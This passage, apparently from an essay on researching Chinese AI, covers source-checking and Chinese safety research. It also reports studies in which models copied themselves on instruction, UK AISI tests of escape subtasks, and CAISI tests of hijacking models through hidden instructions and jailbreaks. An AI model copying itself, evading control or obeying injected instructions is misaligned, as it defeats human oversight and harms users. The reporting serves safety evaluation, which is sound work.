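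Even a correct translation can be too narrow a search term. Chinese writers often describe a model as *kaiyuan* (开源, "open source") when its developer has released the weights but not the training data. *Kaifang quanzhong* (开放权重, "open weights") is more exact, but anyone who searches only for that will miss many articles.

People's names are harder, because many Chinese names look the same in the Latin alphabet. *Chen Danian returns, enters large model race*, a translated article on the website China on China, spells the name of its main subject, the entrepreneur 陈大年, as Chen Danian, Chen Danyan and Chen Dawei. Searching for his name in characters avoids the problem. AI Safety in China often prints names in both forms. Its 26th issue (2026), for example, lists Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the director of Shanghai AI Lab. For common names, it helps to add the person's institution to the search.

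Institutions often have several English names but one usual Chinese name.

| English names | Chinese name to search for |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI; Kimi (its product) | 月之暗面 |
| DeepSeek | 深度求索 |
| Zhipu AI; Z.ai | 智谱 |
| Shanghai AI Lab; Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | 上海人工智能实验室 |
| CAICT; China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 中国信通院 |
| TC260; National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity | 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会 |

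If an article seems to be available only on WeChat, searching for one of its more unusual sentences in quotation marks may turn up a copy on the open web, because news portals such as Sina republish a lot of material. The name of the original publisher often follows the word 来源 ("source") near the top of the republished page.

### Synced, QbitAI and other Chinese outlets

Synced (机器之心) and QbitAI (量子位) are two of the best-known Chinese outlets for AI research. Both explain new papers and models soon after release and run articles written by or with the researchers. Such articles are useful for learning what a team did, but not for judging how important the work is. Synced generally stays closer to the papers, while QbitAI is livelier and more promotional, though nobody seems to have measured which is more accurate.

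The Chen Danian article, apparently from QbitAI in September 2026, is a good example of the livelier style. It opens with "something big has happened" and reports that a 27-billion-parameter model from Chen's new company came second in a CAICT test, only 1.3 percentage points behind DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is nearly 60 times larger. The result may be correct, but it comes from one specialised test of how well models use outside tools. DeepSeek was also replacing V4 Pro, its flagship, with a smaller model that month.

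An article with the word *shice* (实测, "hands-on test") in its headline may not involve any testing. *Kimi K3实测* (2026), posted by the self-published account 老编聊科技 after Kimi K3 came out in July, relied on Moonshot's scores, public leaderboards and posts on X. The business site TMTPost carried another article with the same word in its title, by an AIX Finance reporter who found the model surprisingly strong but frustratingly slow. Articles based on hands-on use are more likely to mention a model's weaknesses.

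The website's name isn't a reliable guide either. The first article was on Phoenix, a large news portal that also has its own technology reporters. Readers can look for the account or author named under the headline instead.

### Tracing a claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 24 October 2026, a few hours after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Beijing Daily reported that the "world's largest open-source model" had broken new ground. It said the model had about three trillion parameters and that its overall intelligence was close to the world's best in several authoritative international tests.

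The next step is to find what the developer claimed. In its technical post, Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3 and as a "3T-class" model. Huxiu's *Kimi Wants Everything, but Its Chips Are Limited* (2026) pointed out that K3.1 Pro had the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, and that Moonshot hadn't repeated pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model.

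Moonshot also named the tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, it reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. "Close to the world's best" fairly describes that result. But Franzen, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), pointed out a weaker result from the same post. On a version of the test for scientific computing, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1%, compared with 63.3% for Opus and 68.1% for Astra.

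The technical post also shows that Beijing Daily called the model open source too early, when Moonshot had only promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on the morning of 5 November, Beijing time.

With the weights online, outsiders could check the model's size and run it without Moonshot's help, though running it took a lot of hardware. At two bytes per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter still needs 1.4 terabytes, and people who can download a model can't necessarily run it at home, according to an article on the news site IT Home (2026).

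The last step is to look for independent tests. Artificial Analysis measured 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly better than Moonshot's own figure. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and ranked it fourth of 215. GPT-6 Astra had 53, according to Song (2026) on the Korean site Wikitree. The index therefore supports Moonshot's claim to be close to the strongest models.

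Kimi did less well on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave models long tasks of their own. Phoenix's report on the weights (2026) had Kimi first among open-weight models in its headline and 13th among all models only in the text. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. Anyone who quotes Beijing Daily in December without checking for newer results would exaggerate how close Kimi is to the frontier.

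How cheap K3.1 Pro looks depends just as much on the comparison. Caiwen's report on the launch (2026) described it as a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, whereas Huxiu calculated that it cost 16 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outside peak hours ($12 against $0.75 for a million tokens in and a million out). Price per token can also mislead, because K3.1 Pro writes at length. It used 150 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

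Some claims in a company's announcement don't appear in its technical report. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced in Chinese that tests by "many parties" had put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro on every measure, including performance, cost and speed, and its English announcement made much the same claim. PyTorchKR compared the announcement with the 51-page technical report and found that the report didn't include this claim and that DeepSeek hadn't published the data behind it. The claim could still be true, and outsiders can test it because DeepSeek released the weights of V4.1 Flash under a licence that lets anyone use them. Early third-party results in Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

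### Judging a source

Someone who reads no Chinese can start by finding out who originally made a claim. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, along with figures on speed and revenue. Within two days, the story was in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), a news brief on TMTPost, the state-run Global Times and many other places. The figures all came from DeepSeek, so the wide coverage did not confirm them independently. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, noted that they covered only two hours of operation.

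Independent evidence must also be about the same thing as the claim it is used to check. Shan and Patel tested Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip in October for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), but DeepSeek's figures are for the 950DT. Their tests help readers understand Huawei's technology but don't confirm DeepSeek's numbers.

What a statement can show depends on who made it. A regulator can announce a rule, a professor can only propose one, and a company is the best source on its own plans but a biased one on its rivals. AI Safety in China usually makes clear who is speaking and with what authority. For example, it distinguished a binding regulation on AI companions from an AI law proposed by scholars at Nanjing University, the third such proposal from a group of academics.

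When a text exists in two languages, it is safest to assume that an editor may have adapted it for different readers. In Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), Global Times told the Huawei story to English-speaking readers as a success for Chinese computing, beginning with the stock market. In 2023, the same newspaper translated an American's New York Times essay about Chinese scientists, and ChinaFile's *The Global Times Translated My Op-Ed. Here's What They Changed* (2023) shows that most of the changes removed or softened criticism of China.

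Models and rules change quickly, so readers should check the date of a test as well as the date of the article reporting it, and whether a draft rule has since become final.

Finally, it helps to find the original wording of any sentence that matters. The headline of Phoenix's report on the Huawei code (2026) gave a speed of 138 tokens per second per chip card, but the text gave that figure per stream, meaning the output to one user. A card can serve many users at once, so the headline made the hardware look much slower than it is. Machine translation wouldn't fix this, because the mistake was in the Chinese headline.

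All of these checks get harder when an article attributes an opinion to "China". The compilers of the reference list warn that even the party-state consists of many bodies and people with their own aims. For instance, *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank considered the risk of losing control of AI a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. In September 2026, the newsletter's 28th brief reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to the same risk. A writer could present either report as China's view, but it is more accurate to name the think tank or the regulator and give the date.

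### What AI research assistants do well and badly

An AI assistant can now do much of this searching. It can try ten Chinese terms at once, translate the results and compare a news report with a 50-page technical report. Assistants have become much better at finding obscure facts online. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% in July 2026 on BrowseComp, a test of questions about such facts. When a Chinese-language counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, came out in spring 2025, the best system answered only 42.9% of the questions, though current assistants would almost certainly do better.

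AI assistants are weaker at reasoning about documents than at finding them. In Artificial Analysis results from October 2026, reported by Franzen, K3.1 Pro scored 31% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26% on GDP.pdf, which tests this skill. The questions are meant to be hard, so these models would do better on ordinary questions about a white paper. But an assistant that finds the right Chinese document can still misread it.

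Assistants can also cite sources badly. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists checked more than 3,000 answers to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The answers came from free versions of the assistants available in spring 2025. Newer versions probably make fewer mistakes, but the study is still a good reason to open every link.

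A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. For *Querying DeepSeek in English and Chinese* (2026), the translator David Cowhig asked DeepSeek the same questions in both languages and got different answers. The comparison was informal, but anyone can repeat it in a few minutes, ideally with an American model as well.

For any important claim, a reader should ask the assistant for the Chinese sentence behind it, the name of the person or body responsible, and a link. She can then search the linked page for that exact sentence without knowing any Chinese. If it isn't there, she shouldn't use the claim. If it is, she can have a second model translate the sentence without showing it the first translation, and ask a Chinese-speaking colleague about anything where the translations differ.

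## Does better knowledge of Chinese work make AI development safer?

In her 2019 talk, Han assumed that people who knew more about Chinese AI would develop the technology more responsibly. There are at least three arguments for this. Chinese safety researchers may have found things that others need. People all over the world run Chinese models, so a weakness in one of them can hurt people anywhere. And false beliefs about a rival can strengthen race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. Each argument needs its own evidence, and in a well-known mathematical model, learning about a rival can make a disaster more likely.

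### Safety research in China

The case for reading Chinese safety research has three premises: the research contains useful results, Western researchers don't know about them, and they would act on them if they did.

Chinese researchers publish plenty of work on AI safety. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, and identified 11 key research groups. The papers' subjects included making language models unlearn hazardous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the latest edition, published in July 2026, counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, and listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about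 one paper in ten.

Output has almost quadrupled since early 2024. Monthly counts go up and down with conference deadlines, and Concordia AI may have become better at finding papers, but probably neither explains an increase that large.

Looking at a few results helps us judge whether anyone outside China needs the papers, which we can't tell from a count. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. It covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. For each danger, the researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no developer should cross. No model crossed a red line. Most had passed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also passed the one for biological and chemical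 weapons. Western companies had published similar thresholds, but each mainly tested its own models, while Shanghai AI Lab ran the same tests on models from many Chinese and Western companies.

Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, commented that the findings "rhyme with" those of Western laboratories. This similarity is reassuring because it suggests that China and the West worry about the same things, but it weakens the claim that the West is missing something. A Western researcher who read all 100 pages would mostly have found confirmation of Western findings, which is still useful, especially when it comes from people with different employers and a different government.

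In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a more surprising result. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, software for running commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Llama produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. OpenAI and Google had rated the risk of self-replication in their own models as low, but the Fudan team argued that much weaker models could already copy themselves.

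The Fudan experiment was easier than a real escape would be, because the models had access to their own weights and nobody was trying to stop them. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a set of tests that split self-replication into smaller tasks. The models it tested could do many of these, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that cloud companies use and to set up copies that would keep running. The Fudan result was therefore a useful warning about one part of the problem.

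Chinese government bodies also publish safety work. Their main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has reported on the dangers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to AI Safety in China, the report dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also discussed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. It proposed eight new standards, six of them to be introduced within one to two years. In March 2026, according to the same source, China's cybersecurity emergency response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak data. The warning applied to OpenClaw users everywhere, but Western security researchers had been describing this kind of attack for years, so they are more likely to find something new in the standards proposals.

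Both of the best-known results above were in English and drew attention abroad, so they aren't evidence that the West ignores important Chinese safety research. Important papers that went unnoticed would be better evidence, but they are hard to find because nobody noticed them. One test, which no one seems to have run, would be to take one month's papers from Concordia AI's list, ask Western specialists which ones contain results they could use, and then ask whether they had already seen those papers.

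### What Chinese companies don't publish

Most of the groups on Concordia AI's list are at universities, while companies build the most capable models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) covers a SemiAnalysis study of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Companies had published results for nine of those 31 models by the day of launch.

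The nine companies may have run tests without publishing them. A count of releases also gives a minor update as much weight as a flagship, and there is no matching figure for American companies, so it can't show which country's developers are more secretive about safety. It does show that reading more Chinese work won't help much with safety testing, because Western engineers can't learn from tests that companies haven't published, even if they read Chinese well.

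Politics limits the research too. Colville warned in China Media Project that the Communist Party's long-term aims seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. In October 2026, Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that independent researchers had "basically no money", though EconoTimes found no figures to confirm how much they receive. A topic may therefore be missing from the Chinese literature because nobody could get permission or funding to study it.

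### Weaknesses in models that everyone can download

The argument from shared models starts with the premise that people outside China use Chinese models a great deal, as Dunivin's figures on research papers showed. It then assumes that flaws in these models can harm people abroad, and that those people could protect themselves better if they knew about the flaws.

When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it examined safeguards as well as abilities. It checked whether the model would help someone with bad intentions, and whether an outsider could hijack the model during agent tasks by hiding instructions in the material it read.

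| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with known attacks | 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated system kept inventing new attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models but less well than American closed ones |
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without public jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safeguards) | Refused most |
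| Writing software to exploit security flaws | Ten tasks of up to 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, graded for detail but not accuracy | Answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones |

Whether GLM-5.2 refuses a request seems to depend mainly on how the request sounds. It refuses users who admit criminal intent, but it will work on an exploit for hours if the task looks like ordinary security research. Public jailbreaks didn't help attackers much and often made its answers less detailed.

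These results are much better than DeepSeek's in September 2025, when CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Under a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Using those figures to describe Chinese models in 2026 would misrepresent GLM-5.2.

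Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused CAISI of using the 2025 report to turn open science into a security scare, and pointed out that it had found no hidden malicious code in DeepSeek's models. He was right about the code, but a model without malicious code can still be easy to hijack.

A more technical problem with the comparison is that CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights on government servers, but tested the American models' safeguards through the companies' own services, which include separate filters for dangerous requests. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might have given different results, particularly on safeguards. The comparison therefore isn't a fair test of which company's engineers take more care, though it is fair for a hospital in Lyon choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and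 paying for Claude, because the download wouldn't include Z.ai's filters.

British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks they set. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven of their attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately included way in, so the result shows only that K3 can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network. The testers also ran only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

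Small differences on these tests mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint report.

Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions. CAICT, a state think tank, found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse, according to AI Safety in China. It has no obvious reason to make Chinese companies look bad, so its finding makes the American findings more believable.

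Knowing about these weaknesses helps honest users. The hospital in Lyon can add its own filters and stop the model from sending emails without permission. This knowledge doesn't help against criminals, who can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model by retraining it or editing its weights. People found these weaknesses by downloading the weights and testing them, which requires no Chinese, so this argument supports funding independent testing more than reading Chinese papers.

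Chinese sources are more useful for finding out what happened next. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that GLM-5.3 had come out in stages, and in October that Kimi had curbed its help with cyberattacks. Someone who read only the July and August tests would have missed both changes. Concordia AI also runs its own tests. In May it mainly found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold, but it had launched a new version of its testing platform a few weeks earlier, so some of that increase may come from changes in the tests.

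### Is the race a fiction?

The third argument is that if American officials and companies wrongly think China is close to winning a race for superhuman AI, they will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Better knowledge of China would correct this mistake, so they would cut fewer corners.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University made a version of this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He thought there was little evidence that China was racing for a form of AI that would let it dominate the world, and that its government cared more about using AI throughout the economy. Americans nevertheless invoked the race as a reason to build faster and regulate less. He feared that the story could become true, because Chinese leaders who saw America racing would have a reason to race too.

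Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a later paper that he co-wrote, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in an essay opposing safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win "global dominance". Andreessen's essay is good evidence that people use the race as an argument against safety rules, but not that they would accept the rules if they stopped believing in the race. A company that dislikes regulation would probably look for another argument.

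The usual reply is that the rivalry is real. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that China's advanced AI threatens American national security. That could be true even if China has no plan to build AGI first, since an army can use a model that is a few months behind the best. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a position between the two, arguing that policy and industry constraints have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

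Events in September 2026 supported both sides. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reported that Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control during his visit to Washington. But the Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals to slow down as "fearmongering", and President Trump still intended to outpace China. Neither government agreed to slow down. An American who followed Chinese sources closely that month would have learned that Beijing worried about some of the same dangers but didn't want to slow down.

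Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, described an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. He noticed that many people who defended American strategy this way began by admitting they weren't experts on China. They may be right that China won't slow down. The claim that America can't slow down alone is more doubtful, because a country with a lead can give up some of it without falling behind. How much it can give up depends on the size of the lead, which is a reason to measure the lead carefully.

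Even accurate information won't remove every misunderstanding. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that hedging one side considers sensible can look like aggression to the other. If both governments build enormous data centres in case the other does, each can know exactly what the other is building and still feel threatened by it.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

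Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached a less comfortable conclusion about information in *Racing to the Precipice*. They used game theory to work out how careful each team would be if several were competing to build the first very powerful AI.

| Quantity | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (*c*) | How good the team is at building AI | 0 to µ, with every value equally likely |
| Safety level (*s*) | How many precautions the team takes, and also the chance that its AI works without a disaster | 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
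| Enmity (*e*) | How much worse it is for a team if a rival succeeds instead | 0 (doesn't matter) to 1 (as bad as a disaster) |

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, *1 − e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Ability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can overtake a more able one by cutting its precautions.

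Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the other team has to reduce its own safety to just below *s − Δ*. It would then win, with a payoff of about *s − Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *(1 − e) × s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when:

*s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently s > Δ ÷ e*

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ ÷ *e* without tempting the other team to overtake. Since safety can't be higher than 1:

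*leader's safety level = min(1, Δ ÷ e)*

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for the case where capabilities are public.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The other team could win by lowering its safety to 0.2, but its payoff would be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the other team would overtake, because it could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and get a higher payoff than the 0.3 from letting the leader win. A leader with a lead of 0.5 or more can choose complete safety without being overtaken. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

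When each team knows only its own capability, the more capable team still wins, but it can't adjust its precautions to the size of its lead. Each team's safety level is its capability divided by *1 + e*, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risks.

If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, *s*. With two teams, each wins half the time. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The reduction also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε ÷ 2, because a disaster becomes more likely in the half of cases where that team wins. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ ÷ (2*e*).

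The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from these formulas and averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| µ | Enmity | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could plausibly say that AI researchers were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that test their models on dozens of benchmarks now know far more about their own capabilities, so comparing the last two columns makes more sense for them. Learning the rival's capability lowers the risk in one row, makes no difference in another and raises it in the other two.

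Public information is dangerous when the two teams are close in capability. If each team knows only its own capability, risk is high only when the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so public information does worse in the rows with a larger µ.

### Correcting mistakes about a rival

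Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about people who are confident and wrong, whereas Armstrong and colleagues compared knowledge with ignorance. Their formula can also show what happens when someone corrects a mistake.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and an American laboratory is 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one but believes it is only 0.1 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.2, although it could have chosen 0.8 and still won. Knowing its true lead would reduce the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%.

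Suppose the American laboratory makes the opposite mistake and believes it is 0.4 ahead when it is only 0.1 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.8. A rival that knows about the mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30%. If the American laboratory learns the truth in time, it will lower its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise to 80%.

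Western observers have both overestimated and underestimated Chinese AI. Schmidt and others exaggerated China's strength in 2017, and many people were surprised by how quickly the gap narrowed after 2023. If the formula is roughly right, accurate reporting on Chinese capabilities would have made the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

### When winning depends partly on luck

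In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added an element of luck. For two states, their rule is equivalent to:

*probability that state 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))*

Here *d* is state 1's score minus state 2's, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. When *d* is 0.2, state 1 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows, luck matters less and the leader's safety level approaches min(1, Δ ÷ *e*), the formula derived above.

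When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting precautions, so both states are more careful. This reduces the danger most when capabilities are public, because two states that know they are evenly matched then have less reason to abandon safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher.

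Nobody knows the value of *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in research, when it is unclear what will work, and high once the remaining steps are well understood. They wrote when many experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has since been faster and easier to predict, so *m* has probably risen, and their warning about public information deserves more attention than it did in 2023.

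Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their results with four historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so America hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The researchers think the Soviet Union might have avoided this race by credibly revealing what it had. They contrast it with the space race, where the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close and pushed America to speed up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Most countries that have publicly fallen far behind in nuclear weapons haven't tried to catch up.

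One case of each kind can illustrate a theory but not test it. The missile race also fits the false-belief argument less well than it seems. America had discovered its mistake by 1961 but kept building, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, perhaps because the programme already had its own budget and supporters. Efforts to calm the AI race through better knowledge of China will probably face a similar problem.

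### Where the race models don't fit

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, only the gap between the top two teams affects the winner's precautions. The frontier companies have mostly been American and compete fiercely with one another. If OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival, learning that Moonshot is stronger than expected won't change Anthropic's best choice unless Moonshot has moved into second place. Information about China could still affect governments, which are more likely to see the race as between two countries.

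In the race models, teams can also keep their capabilities secret. But Chinese companies publish their weights and advertise their scores, and government institutes test their AI models within weeks. A Western researcher who starts reading ChinAI therefore won't make a secret race public. She may learn about a model's abilities slightly sooner, but news of Kimi K3 reached people who had never read a Chinese paper. Those people are much less likely to come across a safety paper from Fudan by accident.

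Real developers also release one model after another rather than winning once and stopping, and a disaster could come from a company that is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined this by counting the loser's precautions towards overall safety as well as the winner's. The risk went up, partly because each side benefited less from its own precautions. This is a reason to worry about weak safeguards in a Chinese model even if an American one is more capable.

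Finally, precautions don't always slow a developer down. Customers are more likely to trust an agent with their email if nobody can hijack it, so Z.ai had a commercial reason to make GLM-5.2 resistant to these attacks. But months of testing do delay a release, and the models fit that kind of safety work better.

### Knowing how a rival makes AI safer

Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies to knowledge of a rival's capabilities. A Western laboratory that learns a Chinese safety technique may learn almost nothing about how far along its rival is, and the technique could make precautions easier to take.

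Their model has no such technique, but it is easy to add one. Let *k* be the amount of speed that a unit of safety costs, so that a team's score becomes *c − k × s*. In the original model, *k* is 1. If both teams know the technique, the same reasoning as before gives:

*leader's safety level = min(1, Δ ÷ (k × e))*

With the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a technique that halves how much safety work slows a team raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 if both teams know it. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If only the trailing team knows the technique, the leader can't go above about 0.27 without being overtaken, because its rival can now be careful and fast at once. The leader then has a lot to gain from reading its rival's papers.

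Knowing how seriously a rival takes safety may help too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a state takes fewer precautions when its rival in a race cares less about a disaster. A laboratory in San Francisco that wrongly assumes Chinese developers don't care about safety will therefore take more risks than it needs to. The hundreds of safety papers that Chinese researchers now write each year could correct that assumption, but SemiAnalysis found that companies published safety results for only 3.6% of their models, which could reinforce it.

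Safety research also reveals information about capabilities. Fudan's experiment was a warning about self-replication, but it also showed how well Qwen could run commands. A method for making models follow instructions more reliably can also make them more useful. If sharing such a method halved both the cost of safety and the leader's advantage, the safety level would return to 0.4, the same as without the method.

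Some theorists have looked for cases where sharing capabilities would be worth the risk. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the trailing country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only for certain sizes of gap between the countries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when two sides are only moderately hostile, the one behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, which is a reason for caution about helping a rival do so.

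## What can Chinese and Western researchers do together, and at what risk?

A safety technique that helps most when both rivals know it has to be shared, and sharing it takes some trust. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) calls mistrust one of the biggest obstacles to cooperation between East Asia and the West. It argues that people blame this mistrust too readily on clashing values, when a good part of it comes from misunderstanding. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was a co-author, and the paper drew on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan.

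One of their examples is China's social credit system. Many Western commentators described it as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, but scholars who studied it found a patchwork of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud and local corruption. In another example, people in the West often assumed that China hardly protected personal data, yet its police ministry banned 100 apps over privacy in November 2019. Chinese scholars at the workshop said their compatriots made a similar mistake by judging the whole West by the United States, whose privacy rules are quite different from Europe's.

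These examples show that misunderstandings exist, but not that they matter more than real disagreements. To show that, someone would have to correct people's mistakes and measure whether those people became more willing to work together. Better knowledge could also reduce trust. A reader who learns that there is no single social credit score may also learn how the police use AI to track Uyghurs, and that the rules limiting what data shopping apps collect don't restrict the police. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain, including about the state's power over individuals and the mixing of civilian and military research, which are the subjects that most worry critics of collaboration.

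Ó hÉigeartaigh's group also argues that people can agree on a rule for different reasons. Some people defend human rights on the basis of Western philosophy, for example, and others on the basis of Buddhism. Critics reply that such agreements may be too thin to require anything, or may collapse because the parties share no deeper commitment. The group thinks several independent justifications make a rule sturdier because it can survive the loss of one. That is persuasive for a specific rule, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but less so for "respect privacy". That principle appears in both the Beijing AI Principles and Western codes, but it doesn't settle whether researchers may film students without asking.

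Even a good rule achieves little if governments and companies ignore it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues point to scientists who helped the Cold War powers control nuclear arms. They also cite Google, which gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and engineers in China would risk much more by protesting publicly.

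### The Duke-MTMC dataset

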